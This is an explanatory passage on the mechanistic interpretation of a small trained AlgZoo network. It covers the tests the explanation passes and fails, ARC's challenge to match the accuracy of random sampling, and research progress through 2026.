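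The size of these matrices' largest eigenvalue is between 0.76 and 1.05 if the largest number comes first and between 1.37 and 2.91 if it comes second. This size roughly measures how much a matrix amplifies a persistent pattern of activations. Three directions account for 94% to 98% of the variance in the output scores in the first case, while a single direction accounts for 87% to 93% in the second.

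These directions are weighted sums of many units, which could explain why almost every ablation does damage even though the output depends mainly on two or three quantities. A short list of neurons may therefore be the wrong kind of summary for this network.

### How the explanation does on each test

The formulas, the handmade network and the readers' findings together give a mixed result on the tests from earlier sections.

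| Test | Evidence so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single-unit correlation | Formulas for five neurons and a close fit for four | Passed for those neurons |
| Ablation | Almost every removal badly hurts accuracy | Passed for the named neurons, but the unexplained ones matter too |
| Small sufficient set | A handmade network with 22 neurons performs the task | Passed by rebuilding; no reported keep-only or refitting test |
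| Intervention | Changed inputs, but no reported swaps of activations | Untried |
| Predicted accuracy | No estimate that matches sampling | Failed so far |

The network would very probably fail a test that kept only the five readable neurons, because removing almost any one of the other 11 already does serious damage, and this test would remove them all. Refitting the readout to the five might not be enough. They hold the maximum and some information about recent positions, but nothing in the formulas indicates that they retain the position of a second-largest number that arrived early in the sequence.

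The formulas predict how an intervention would affect neuron 7. After the network reads 0.5 and 1.2, neurons 2 and 4 have the values 0.5 and 0.7. Someone could replace these with 0.5 and 1.5, their values after 0.5 and 2.0. If the next number is 0.3, neuron 7 should then become 1.7 instead of 0.9. This prediction would probably hold, because it follows almost directly from the weights. It is much harder to predict whether the final answer would change as if the network had read 2.0, since the other 11 neurons would still reflect 1.2.

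The failure to predict accuracy is the most serious, and we can measure it by comparison with random sampling. Keane's analysis of two-number sequences would suggest an accuracy of 100%, which is 4.7 percentage points too high. That estimate is about as accurate as one from testing the network on 20 random sequences, according to the formula for sampling error given earlier. Using the handmade network's 99% as the estimate would be about as accurate as testing 33 sequences. Testing 10,000 sequences would typically give an error of 0.2 points and take about 29 million multiplications, which a computer can do in well under a second.

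ARC has posed a public challenge to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on this network with the same amount of computation. A method that always returned 95% would do well on this one network by luck. ARC therefore suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the network's accuracy significantly, and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. Averaging over networks trained from different random starts would be a better test but takes more work. AlgZoo includes five more networks of the same shape for this purpose.

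For most of the larger AlgZoo networks, including this one, ARC would consider success a major research breakthrough. ARC expects a solution to combine, mostly by algorithm, features like the leave-one-out maxima with the symmetry-based checks that worked for the 32-parameter network.

### Progress since January 2026

As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published a solution. In a talk on 31 August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described networks of this kind as remarkably challenging to interpret fully. He proposed matching the accuracy of sampling as a practical intermediate target.

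The main published advance in the meantime is the method for wide random networks described earlier. ARC hopes to move from random networks to trained ones, where good estimation methods are hard to design "even for tiny models".

A mechanistic method may also need more than the finished weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) proposes what it calls a bold conjecture, which extends the matching sampling principle from sampling to every other way of estimating a network's performance, provided that the mechanistic method also receives the training trajectory or the process that selected the parameters. The conjecture would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play. Both readers worked from the finished 432-parameter network, so their difficulties are weak evidence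 about what a method with access to its training history could do.

*Returning to ARC*, an August 2026 essay by the organisation's returning executive director, separates two claims behind ARC's programme. The director thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. The 432-parameter network is weak evidence against the second claim, because ordinary training produced it and people have not fully explained it by hand. However, ARC hopes eventually to find explanations by gradient descent, the same kind of search that finds the networks, and the attempts on this network have not tested that approach.
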